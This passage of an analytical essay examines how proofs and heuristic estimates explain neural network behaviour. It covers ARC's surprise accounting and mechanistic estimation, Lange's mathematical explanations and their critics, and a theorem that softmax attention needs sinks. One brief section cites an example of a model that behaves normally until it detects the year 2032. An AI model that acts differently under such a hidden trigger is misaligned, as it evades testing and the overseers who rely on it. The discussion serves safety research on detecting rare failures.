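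The choice of reference class can change how explanations rank. If NOT gates appeared on only one connection in ten, finding exactly one in each of the eight pairs at the start would be more surprising. The total surprise of the explanation that adds only the pattern of NOT gates would rise from 107.17 bits to about 114, making it worse than the explanation that mentions only the final gate. The total for the full explanation would rise from 23 bits to about 30, which would still be the lowest by far. A small difference in total surprise is therefore weak evidence that one explanation is better, since a change of reference class can reverse it, although a large difference can survive the change.

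Hilton concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem remains unresolved. The problem would be more serious for a neural network, because there is no obvious set of "typical" networks equivalent to the set of circuits with gates chosen by coin flips.

Another reader pointed out that the method resembles minimum description length, which favours the model of a dataset that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Hilton agrees that the basic idea is the same but says the problem is different. Given the 256 outputs as data, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting has to explain why the existing circuit behaves as it does. This reply seems right, although it doesn't remove the dependence on a reference class.

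### Whether an estimate can give assurance

A more practical worry is that an explanation open to revision gives no assurance. Someone who stopped after noticing the pattern of NOT gates would have expected about 56 of the 256 outputs to be FALSE, but none are. That mistake is harmless, but an estimate could just as easily predict no failures and miss a pattern that causes some.

Hilton answers that confidence should come from a thorough search for structure. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) admits that an estimator can perform terribly if its assumption of independence is false, but argues that there must then be a better argument that would correct it. Even if that is true, somebody still has to find that argument. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's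 parameters could hide structure in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch training and record the structure as it forms. Proofs are safer if some structure is missed, because overlooking it only loosens a proved bound but can make an estimate wrong.

Another difficulty is that nobody can check that a large network never does something harmful, whereas all 256 inputs of the circuit can be checked. Hilton suggests starting from a weaker fact that sampling can support, such as that fewer than one input in a million leads to a harmful output, then finding the best explanation of that fact and calculating how likely a harmful output is under that explanation. In the circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of why at least 99% of outputs are TRUE, and it shows that all of them are.

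### Estimating without sampling

By 2025, ARC was focusing on a test that is easier to run than counting surprise. *Competing with sampling* proposes that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, a method that uses only that structure can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

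The method has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it can't rely on the assumption that untried inputs behave like those already tried. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n input bits has an average output of 0, but the first hundred inputs tried all give 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs unless there was a reason to expect them to behave like the first hundred.

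This requirement partly answers an objection to treating explanation as the removal of surprise. A falling barometer makes a storm unsurprising without explaining it. Similarly, after a circuit has output 1 a hundred times, another 1 is unsurprising but still unexplained. *Competing with sampling* says that methods based on sampling "merely infer the existence of a reason".

The most developed result is for untrained networks with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network when its inputs follow a normal distribution. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network. The method starts from the known input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each unit, how the units vary together, and further statistics that measure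 departures from a normal distribution. It is heuristic because it ignores most statistics above a chosen order K.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers, their best estimation method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same average error, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes that the units apply polynomial functions and that the error allowed is small enough. So a heuristic estimator can carry a formal guarantee, though this one covers only the average error across random networks and doesn't limit the error for any particular network.

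In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the estimates outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the current programs often take longer than sampling in practice.

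The advantage was larger for rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when an event's probability is below 1 in 5,695. For probabilities a hundred times lower, the heuristic estimates had a typical error of less than 30%. Rare events are ARC's main practical interest. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a change in behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

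### Networks that have been trained

These results do not yet extend to trained networks, because training can make some of the ignored statistics important. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. In earlier experiments on rare outputs of small language models, methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output.

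ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, some of which read a list of numbers and must give the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. Its decision depends on comparing two coefficients in each of six regions of possible inputs. ARC's researchers counted 14 bits of optimisation in the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 in which coefficient is larger in four of the regions, and about 22 in the other two regions, where the coefficients agree to within one part in 2,048. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training supplied, so they consider this network fully explained. Their analysis also predicts its error rate, about 1 in 13,000.

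The researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of the larger network's 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. They still count the trained network as unexplained because they cannot use what they know to estimate its accuracy in a way that is competitive with sampling.

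For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its performance from its structure, which need not involve human understanding. *Competing with sampling* suggests that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Such an explanation could let an algorithm predict how often the network fails, but it would not meet Räz's requirement that people be able to grasp it.

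## Mathematical necessity in explanations of physical facts

A heuristic estimate gives a network's likely behaviour, whereas a proof shows that the network has to behave in a certain way. Philosophers of science disagree about whether showing that something had to happen explains why it did. Most of their examples come from outside computing, and in those examples the mathematics is easier to separate from the facts about the world.

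### Twenty-three strawberries

A mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) explains her failure by the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3. He thinks this explains both why she failed this time and why she fails every time she tries.

Lange calls such explanations "distinctively mathematical" and holds that they are not causal, although they may mention causes. He accepts that having 23 strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, since she would have succeeded with 24. But in this explanation, the number matters because it helps make success mathematically impossible. Her failure is then more necessary than any law about a particular force could make it, because arithmetic, unlike the laws of gravity or electricity, could not have been different.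 Lange later placed these cases in a wider category, "explanations by constraint", which explain a fact by deriving it from something more necessary than ordinary laws of nature.

The argument also needs facts that could have been otherwise, such as that strawberries don't multiply when someone hands them out. Lange treats these facts as part of the question. He says the same about attempts to cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once in a single walk, which the layout of the bridges made impossible. If a bridge had collapsed during a walk, that walk would not have counted as an attempt.

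### At least four equilibria

Lange's second example is a lower bound on the number of equilibria of a double pendulum. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the weight at the end of another, with both swinging in the same vertical plane. Two angles, α for the upper arm and β for the lower, fix its position. An equilibrium is a position in which both weights stay still if placed there at rest. Lange gives two explanations of why there are at least four equilibria.

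The causal explanation uses the forces. If the upper weight has mass m and an arm of length L, the lower has mass M and an arm of length K, and g is the strength of gravity, the potential energy is

U(α, β) = −(m + M)gL cos α − MgK cos β.

The weights stay still where the slope of U is zero in both angles, which requires sin α = 0 and sin β = 0. Each arm must therefore point straight down or up, which gives exactly four equilibria.

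The mathematical explanation uses only the shape of the set of possible positions. Each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the pairs (α, β) form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Lange imagines distorting this surface until the height of every point equals the energy there. The equilibria are then the bottoms, the peaks and the saddle points, which are like mountain passes. For a surface with one hole,

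number of minima − number of saddle points + number of maxima = 0.

The surface must have a lowest point and a highest point, so it must also have at least two saddle points, for a total of at least four equilibria. In the simple double pendulum, both arms point down at the lowest point and up at the highest. The saddle points are the two positions with one arm up and the other down.

This argument doesn't depend on which forces act, so Lange also applies it to double pendulums with unevenly dense weights or with springs attached. It does use Newton's second law to infer from zero net force that a pendulum at rest stays at rest. Lange replies that this law is more necessary than the laws of particular forces, because it would still have held if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

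The topological argument cannot explain why a particular pendulum has exactly four equilibria, and Lange notes that the exact number differs between types. The positions of a single pendulum, for example, form a circle, so the corresponding argument guarantees at least two equilibria, ordinarily straight down and straight up. If we rotate the plane in which the pendulum swings fast enough about a vertical axis, the arm can also rest at an angle on either side, which makes four equilibria, but the argument still guarantees only two. Finding the actual number requires working with the forces, as *On the Equilibria and Bifurcations of a Rotating Double Pendulum* (2022) does when it examines which equilibria exist across a wide range of settings and where they change.

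So the bound limits the exact number without determining it, roughly as the certified range [2, 6] did for the two-unit network's output of 4. But Lange has a good argument that the topological result explains why different double pendulums all have at least four equilibria. Take a simple double pendulum and a second one with uneven weights and several springs. We could calculate the equilibria of each and find at least four in both cases, but the two calculations would make this look like a coincidence. The topological argument identifies what the pendulums have in common. It also explains why a double pendulum can't have just two equilibria when a single pendulum can. The second arm adds a second angle, which turns the circle into a torus. Removing that arm changes the minimum number of equilibria, so the two theorems together come close to meeting Woodward's requirement, which a single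 region guarantee did not.

The proof has a gap. *Not so distinctively mathematical explanations* (Jha, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the count is valid only if the energy is a "Morse function", a condition that Lange does not state. Roughly, this means that the energy surface must not be too flat at any equilibrium. For example, if a double pendulum has the energy sin α + sin β − sin(α + β), both slopes are zero only where cos α = cos β = cos(α + β). This gives just three equilibria: both angles 0°, both 120° or both 240°. The first is a "monkey saddle", which has three ways down instead of two and counts as two ordinary saddle points in the formula.

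Jha and colleagues argue that we can't tell whether the condition holds without examining the forces, so the explanation is causal after all. They are right about the missing condition, but this only partly undermines the explanation. Almost any small change in the forces removes exceptions like this one by splitting the monkey saddle into ordinary saddles. A theorem by Lazar Lyusternik and Lev Schnirelmann also guarantees at least three equilibria for every smooth energy function on a torus, Morse or not, so a weaker bound holds with much less information about the forces.

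### Running the deduction backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that the deductions in Lange's explanations can also be reversed. Suppose Mary did share her strawberries equally among her three children. Since 3 does not divide 23, she did not have 23 strawberries. This deduction uses the same arithmetic and is just as necessary, but it doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. Similarly, we can deduce that a pendulum with fewer than four equilibria is not a double pendulum, but how somebody built it is the better explanation of why it isn't one.

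This is the flagpole problem again. Craver and Povich conclude that mathematics has no direction of its own, so an explanation's direction has to come from facts about the world, such as the fact that the children's portions came from Mary's pile.

According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange replies that an empirical fact can serve in such an explanation only if people understand it to be part of the task or arrangement in question. Having 23 strawberries and three children defines what the mother is trying to do, but having shared some strawberries equally is not part of what it means to lack 23 of them.

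Craver and Povich had anticipated this reply. They say that one can put the extra fact into the question, for instance by asking why there were not 23 strawberries in the pile that Mary shared equally among her three children. The question is now partly about the equal sharing, but the answer is no better than before. Lange would need a rule for deciding which facts really define an arrangement, and they do not see how he could provide one. The 2020 article also finds his reply unsatisfactory. The reply seems seriously weak, because "what people understand the task to be" can change with the wording of a question while the facts stay the same.

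A region guarantee has the same weakness. If the loan network refuses everyone in a region and has just approved an applicant, she must be outside that region. Her approval is a good reason to believe that her income or debt lies outside the stated ranges, but it doesn't explain why it does.

### Whether necessity does the explaining

Saatsi (2018), in *A pluralist account of non-causal explanation in science and mathematics*, agrees that the mother's failure to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children was mathematically necessary and that the explanation is probably not causal, but doubts that the necessity explains the failure. We could prove by logic alone, without general arithmetic, that 23 things do not divide into three equal groups. Someone who had only that proof would know that the mother was bound to fail, but would understand very little about why. Basic arithmetic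 does not make the failure any more necessary, but it lets us work out what would have happened with other numbers. For example, she could have divided 24 strawberries equally among three children, or 22 between two.

Saatsi thinks the explanation really comes from this dependence on the numbers, which would make it similar to ordinary causal explanations. He gives another example, which asks why two one-kilogram objects have a combined mass of two kilograms, given that masses add. The answer "because 1 + 1 = 2" is a necessary truth but explains hardly anything. Saatsi grants that his approach may not cover every case in Lange's book, and Lange argues that some explanations by constraint give no information about this kind of dependence.

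Saatsi's objection is even stronger for networks. Once we fix the two-unit network's formula and the input (2, 1), the output of 4 is as necessary as the fact that 3 does not divide 23. Every output of a network that computes a fixed function is necessary in this way, including outputs that nobody understands. So showing that an output had to occur does not by itself distinguish an explanation from a mere calculation. A trace of the arithmetic and the algebra that reduces the network to y = 2·x1 both show that the output is necessary, but the algebra explains the output better because it also shows what the output depends on.

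Saatsi raises a separate doubt about the double pendulum. He says there would be at least eight equilibria if the forces pulled the weights up when they were above the pivot and down when they were below it, and at least twelve with three identical magnets spaced evenly around the pivot. The number of equilibria therefore depends on the forces as well as on the torus, so an explanation of the number has to include both. Both cases are consistent with Lange's bound, which is a minimum of four.

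### Causal facts among the premises

*Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?* (Jha, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that facts about causes provide the explanation in all of Lange's examples. One example is that, at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the equator has the same temperature. If we start at a point 5 degrees warmer than the one opposite and walk halfway round the equator, we end at a point 5 degrees cooler than the one opposite. If temperature varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere along the way.

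But temperature does not have to vary continuously. Jha and colleagues cite experiments in which it jumps at the boundary between a liquid and its vapour, and a difference that can jump from 5 to −5 need not pass through zero. Whether the temperature jumps depends on physical processes. Jha and colleagues also accuse Lange of inconsistency. He counts the bell-shaped spread of a diffusing gas as causally explained, because the derivation relies on a symmetry that results from the molecules' motion. They see no relevant difference between relying on that symmetry and relying on continuity.

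They make a similar argument about the strawberries. The arithmetic applies only because strawberries stay whole and keep their mass as they change hands. Lange makes these facts part of the question, but they argue that this leaves almost nothing physical to explain. Their series of questions runs from why 23 divided by 3 is 7.66… to why 23 strawberries do not divide evenly among three children. The last question is the first one with physical details added. If that is enough for a distinctively mathematical explanation, nearly every use of mathematics in science qualifies, which makes the label uninformative.

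Lange (2025) rejects these objections in *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, denying that his account is inconsistent, that it makes such explanations too common or too thin to show anything about explanation, and that he manipulates the facts he sets out to explain.

Jha and colleagues are right that mathematics by itself never guarantees anything about strawberries. But an argument can need a premise that explains little. Someone who asks why the mother failed already assumes that strawberries stay whole, and wants to know about the numbers 23 and 3. Their argument does show that the necessity belongs to the conditional claim that if the strawberries behave like separate, lasting objects, she fails.

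A guarantee about a network depends on the computer running the function F, just as the explanation about temperature depends on temperature being continuous. The computer did not run F when rounding turned an output of 4 into 0.

### What kind of thing a network is

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a neural network is an abstract object, most plausibly a mathematical one, rather than a physical process. His first reason is that textbooks define machine learning models as procedures for fitting a function to data, and people who ask for explanations want to know how that function behaves. His second is that models are software, and a program is a specification that many machines can run, so it is not identical with what happens inside any one of them. On this view, strictly speaking, nothing in a network causes its output, and explanations of outputs are non-causal.

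Buijsman still thinks that outputs depend on inputs in a way that supports explanation. If the input had been different, the output might have been too. He finds that changes to an input, a dataset or an internal part of the model can satisfy all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we remove the word "cause" from them.

Buijsman also has an answer to the problem of direction. When a program runs, the input comes before the output, and changing the output by hand would not change the input, so the input can explain the output but not the reverse. This fits what Craver and Povich said about strawberries, because he gets the direction from how machines run programs and not from the equations.

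The order of execution does not help with theorems about every possible model. Buijsman's example uses three criteria for whether a test is fair to two groups. The test should give the same share of positive results in each group, detect the same share of true cases and clear the same share of non-cases. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B carry a disease. A test that detects 90% of carriers and wrongly flags 10% of non-carriers meets the second and third criteria, but it flags 50% of group A and 26% of group B. No test can meet all three criteria unless the groups have equal rates of disease or the test flags carriers and non-carriers equally often and is therefore useless.

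Buijsman classes this as an explanation by constraint, and it is convincing. It explains why designers who fix one kind of unfairness keep encountering another. Like the bound on equilibria, it doesn't explain why a particular system violates one criterion and not another, or how large the violation is.

Other philosophers treat networks as causal systems. Buijsman quotes Erasmus and colleagues on a network that reads mammograms. They describe inputting the image and each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. Mechanistic accounts similarly treat a unit's activation, the number it outputs for a given input, as a cause that researchers can change directly to see the effect.

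In the two-unit network at (2, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 3. Setting h1 to 0 and leaving h2 alone lowers the output from 4 to 3. Setting h2 to 0 instead lowers it to 1, which is below the certified minimum of 2. No change of input within the region can do that. The guarantee still holds, because it covers changes to the inputs and not to the units. These changes show that the second unit keeps the output above the minimum here, which we can't learn from the guarantee alone.

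Andrés Páez rejects the starting point of Erasmus and colleagues, that accounts of explanation developed for natural phenomena carry over to deep networks.

The table shows what each position implies for the guarantee that the output is at least 2 throughout the region.

| View of networks | What the guarantee is | What it still needs in order to explain an output |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical objects (Buijsman) | A theorem about the thing that people want explained | Information about which changes would alter the output |
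| Causal systems (Erasmus and colleagues, mechanistic accounts) | A general claim about a physical process, true if the machine runs F | The same information, plus the causes inside the network |
| Not suited to accounts made for natural phenomena (Páez) | A reliable statement about outputs | A reason to call it an explanation other than its fit with such an account |

The first two views differ less than they appear to. On Buijsman's view, an explanation needs no premise about the computer when the question is about the function. But a person who asks why the bank's system refused her is asking about something that happened on a machine, so the explanation does need that premise. On both views, an explanation also identifies what makes a difference to the output, which the guarantee does not do. If Páez is right, the consequence is larger, because a guarantee could satisfy Hempel's model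 or Woodward's without explaining a network's output.

### What a network could compute

Some theorems about networks establish only that something is possible, such as the universal approximation theorem, which Buijsman cites to support his view that models approximate functions. A small case shows how such a result works. No ReLU network outputs the exact square of a for every a between 0 and 4, but this one comes close:

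F(a) = ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(a − 1) + 2·ReLU(a − 2) + 2·ReLU(a − 3).

Its graph consists of four straight pieces with slopes 1, 3, 5 and 7. It gives the exact square at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. At 1.5, for example, it outputs 2.5 instead of 2.25. Halving the length of the pieces cuts the largest error to a quarter, so with enough units we can get as close to the square as we like.

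This explains how such a network could compute squares to any required accuracy. But, as Räz noted of the general theorem, the construction does not match the way people train networks. If someone trained a network with four units on examples of numbers and their squares, training might put the bends at points other than 1, 2 and 3, or produce a poor network even though a good one exists. To find out how the trained network computes its outputs, we would have to look at its own parameters.

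The theorem is more useful when training fails. If a network with plenty of units is bad at squaring numbers, we can rule out the explanation that no network of that size could do better, and look for the fault in the data or the training.

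## The theorem that softmax attention needs a sink

The universal approximation theorem guarantees only that some suitable network exists. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that every network of a certain kind that does a certain task well must have an attention sink, a pattern also common in large language models. The theorem therefore seems to explain something inside networks that people use, although extending it from its task to those networks needs as much scrutiny as the proof.

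### Weight that piles up on the first token

As in the max-of-K transformer, softmax gives a positive weight to each token that an attention head can attend to, and these weights add up to 1. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head can give some tokens more weight than others, but it can't lower all the weights at once.

In many heads, most of the weight goes to the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. The first token is often just a marker for the beginning of the sequence. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured sinks in the Llama 3.1 language models. In the largest model, 78% of the 16,128 heads gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. Sinks make models harder to compress and can mislead people who use attention weights to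 judge which words matter.

Sinks could be an accident of how people train models. Ran-Milo asks whether some tasks require them.

### A task that mostly requires doing nothing

Each token in Ran-Milo's task is a list of at least five numbers. The first three give its type: (1, 0, 0) for the first token, (0, 1, 0) for a "trigger" and (0, 0, 1) for every ordinary token. The remaining numbers are random, except in the first token, where they are all zero. Each sequence has one trigger, at a random position after the first. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens from the second up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zeros.

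Suppose the second token is (0, 0, 1, 0.4, −0.2) and the third is the trigger, (0, 1, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The correct output at the third position is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3), and at every other position it is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Ran-Milo measures error as the largest distance between output and target at any position in any possible sequence. The three theorems concern softmax attention and ReLU attention. ReLU attention sets each weight to ReLU(score) divided by the number of visible tokens after the first.

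| Model | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, softmax | Error at most η | With probability at least 1 − δ, every position except the trigger puts a weight of at least 1 − ε on the first token |
| Several layers, softmax | Error at most η, trigger at position 3 or later | With probability at least 1 − δ, some layer does so at some position that is neither the first nor the trigger |
| One layer, ReLU | None | Some model has zero error and puts no weight on the first token at any position except possibly the trigger |

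However small we choose ε and δ, there is a small enough η. How small η must be also depends on the sequence length, the size of the tokens and the distribution of their content, which must not put too much probability in a narrow range.

The proof of the ReLU theorem sets the score to 1 if the head is at the trigger and the token it scores is not the first, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the head at the trigger gives the three tokens weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which produces the correct average. At an ordinary token, all the weights are 0, so the output is exactly zero.

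### Why an accurate softmax model needs a sink

A softmax head could output zero at an ordinary token in three ways. It could put nearly all its weight on a token that contributes nothing, which is a sink. It could make the contributions cancel: if one token contributes 4 and another −2, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give a total of zero. Or it could make every ordinary token contribute nothing. The proof rules out cancellation and then shows that a model which erases ordinary tokens will fail at the trigger. For positions before the trigger, it goes roughly as follows:

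1. The first token sees only itself, so the output there is its own contribution. The target is zero, so that contribution is at most η in size.
2. An ordinary token in second place sees only the first token and itself. Nothing can cancel its own contribution, so that contribution multiplied by its weight is at most 2η.
3. Adding tokens to a sequence can only lower the softmax weight of those already there. So an ordinary token's weighted contribution to its own output stays within 2η in longer sequences. Its weighted contribution to a later ordinary token's output is at most 4η, because that later token has nothing substantial to cancel it with.
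4. Suppose a weight of at least ε still goes to tokens other than the first. Some ordinary token must then get a fair share of it, so its contribution before weighting must be tiny. The model has erased that token's content.
5. If this happens with more than negligible probability, we can find two erased tokens that differ noticeably in just one content number. Put each in turn before a trigger at position 3. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs can differ only in how strongly they reflect the trigger, which moves them along a single line. With two or more content numbers, we can choose one whose changes do not follow that line, so the model makes a large error.

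For positions after the trigger, Ran-Milo shows that the trigger must get almost no attention weight, then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence and applies the earlier result.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) derives the single-layer theorem from a more general one. It adds that a model with zero error would have to put a weight of exactly 1 on the first token at every position except the trigger. Softmax gives every visible token nonzero weight, so no softmax model can solve the task perfectly.

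The multi-layer theorem is much weaker. It does not identify the sink's layer or position, and its proof uses only position 2. If no layer has a sink there, the second token has a weight of at least ε in each of the D layers and at least ε^D overall, so the bound on its contribution is 2η/ε^D. With ε = 0.1, this is 200η for two layers but 2 × 10³² η for 32 layers, the depth of the smallest Llama 3.1 model. At that depth, the proof would work only if the error were far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, though the theorem may well hold for larger errors.

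A sink at position 2 is also not what most people mean by the term. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) leaves out the first half of each sequence when measuring sinks, because early tokens can attend to few tokens other than the first. The theorem also assumes a stack of only attention layers. Real transformers have other layers in between, and residual connections that add each layer's input to its output.

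### Sinks in small trained models

Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, a model with one softmax head put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except 8. A ReLU model was about as accurate and put almost no attention on the first token.

In models with two layers and two heads per layer, sinks again appeared in every softmax head and in no ReLU head. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, sinks appeared in only some heads. These larger models had residual connections, so they are some evidence that the result extends beyond the theorem's assumptions.

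The experiments also allow more error than the proof does. Training stopped once the largest error in a batch of sequences fell below 0.01. With ε = 0.1 and the proof's constants, the argument for positions before the trigger needs an error below about 0.00002. The proof therefore does not guarantee sinks in these models, and the experiments are separate evidence that accurate softmax models have them. The max-of-K proofs had a similar gap, since the models were more accurate than the proofs could show.

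### What the ReLU contrast isolates

The comparison with ReLU attention is the best reason to count this theorem as an explanation, because it shows that the same task no longer requires a sink when ReLU replaces softmax. The certified range for the two-unit network, by contrast, covered no change that would have altered the answer. The softmax theorems also hold regardless of how the model was trained, so the sink can't be a quirk of one training method.

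Ran-Milo's proof depends on the total attention weight being unable to fall to zero. The paper concludes that the fundamental cause of sinks is normalization, the requirement that the weights add up to 1, but the proof also works if they add up to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of another.

The explanation also depends on the head having no other way to output nothing. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares ordinary models with ones that keep softmax but pass the head's output through a gate that can shrink it. The gated models put much less weight on the first token throughout training, even though their softmax weights still add up to 1. Ran-Milo acknowledges gated attention as an exception. A better explanation is that a head needs a sink if it sometimes has to output nothing and can do so only through its attention weights.

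Evidence from language models broadly agrees. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, report that *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) prevented sinks in models with up to a billion parameters by replacing softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight separately. However, removing softmax can worsen performance. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) discusses Softpick, a form of attention that needs no sink and comes close to softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones. Its designers attribute this to attention heads that "die". ReLU attention does as well as softmax on Ran-Milo's task, but that does not guarantee that a large language model could do without softmax as easily.

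### Explaining a pattern by the job it does

The proof reasons from correct outputs back to the weights, much as one can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow without explaining the height. In a running model, the weights produce the output, so a correct output of zero is evidence of a sink but doesn't cause one.

Ran-Milo calls sinks "functionally essential", which suggests a reply. People often explain a part by what it does, for example by saying that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. This explanation is not backwards if some process favoured hearts because earlier ones pumped blood. For a network, that process is training. The network would have a sink because training made its error very small, and no softmax model of this kind can have such a small error without one.

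I see nothing wrong with the form of this reply. Functional explanations are often weak because something else could have done the same job, and the theorem rules that out here.

The proof rules out every alternative to the sink within its class of models, whereas a mechanical pump can replace the heart in circulating blood. In Lange's terms, the proof gives an explanation by constraint.

The reply assumes that training succeeded, which the theorem does not prove. Without that assumption, the theorem explains only why no softmax model can do this task accurately without a sink, which is still useful when an attempt to build one fails. Ran-Milo expects that penalising attention to the first token would either make a head worse at outputting nothing or lead the model to recreate the sink elsewhere.

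### From the task to Gemma and Llama

The case for applying the theorem to language models rests mainly on two attention heads that seem to do a similar job. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, and Guo and colleagues examined one in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B.

| | Ran-Milo's task | Gemma 7B head | Llama 2-7B head |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is active | At a trigger token | When the previous token is an apostrophe | On computer code |
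| What it does then | Averages the tokens after the first | Attends sharply to the apostrophe | Attends to various tokens |
| What it does otherwise | Outputs zero | Attends to the first token, whose contribution is the smallest | Attends to the first token on Wikipedia text |

Neither head computes an average of everything so far. The Gemma head picks out one token, and Ran-Milo says the analysis applies "almost as-is" to such tasks but leaves the formal treatment to future work. The Llama head matches less closely because it responds to a type of text rather than a single trigger.

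It would also be circular to infer from a sink that a head's job is to do nothing and then use that job to explain the sink. Guo and colleagues have evidence about the Llama head that doesn't depend on where its attention goes. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia text, which shows that the head contributes little there.

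Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to make a particular head output zero, and other parts of the model might cancel or tolerate an unwanted output. Barbero and colleagues trained language models of about 120 million parameters on passages of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token passages had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer passages had many, yet their prediction errors were comparable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the measure counted only heads with a high average weight on the first token and could miss a sink at a few positions. But it shows that softmax and ordinary language modelling don't always produce the widespread sinks that people want explained.

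Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a different function, which is to slow the mixing of information between tokens in attention layers. Too much mixing makes the tokens' representations hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning marker. Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models, and the share of Llama 3.1 heads with strong sinks does rise with size, from 46% to 73% to 78%, an increase the theorem does not explain.

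Some sinks may do something other than switch a head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes "broadcast" sinks, which send a substantial contribution to other tokens. Ran-Milo's proof does not explain these, because the sinks in the theorem contribute almost nothing.

### Necessity and training dynamics

Guo and colleagues attribute sinks to how training proceeds. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict characters in sequences based on letter-pair frequencies in Shakespeare. When the current character was a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character was a copy of the previous one. Otherwise, the next character depended only on the current one. The attention head learned to copy after those three characters and formed a sink after any other character.

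They explain this by two changes that reinforce each other. If the first token contributes little, training shifts attention weight towards it, because that keeps unhelpful contributions out of the output. As its weight grows, training shrinks its contribution further. In a simplified model, they proved that the first token's score grows with the logarithm of training time when its contribution stays small and constant. The pattern was similar in copies of the language model OLMo-7B saved at different stages of training. In one layer, the average weight on the sink tokens rose quickly and settled above 0.9, while their contributions shrank.

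Guo and colleagues' simplified model can also reach the lowest possible error without a sink, if the first token's contribution cancels those of the other tokens. This works because the analysis treats the mix of other tokens as fixed. Cancellation fails in Ran-Milo's task, where the content varies and the first token must itself output zero. A sink is therefore optional in the simplified model, and only the course of training can explain why one forms. In Ran-Milo's single-layer task, any training method that reaches a small enough error must produce a sink, so the course of training explains how and when the sink forms, but not why the finished model has one.

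The accounts do compete over real language models, where it is unclear whether a head could work as well without a sink. The ReLU experiments can't settle this, because Guo and colleagues also predicted from their own theory that ReLU attention would remove sinks, and in their task it did. Better evidence would come from searching for softmax models like Barbero and colleagues' short-passage models, which predicted equally well without sinks.

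The accounts may also complement each other. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training keeps making extreme scores more extreme. In Ran-Milo's task, a sink could therefore keep growing long after the model has become accurate. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) likewise argues that softmax's response to training can itself lead to sinks.

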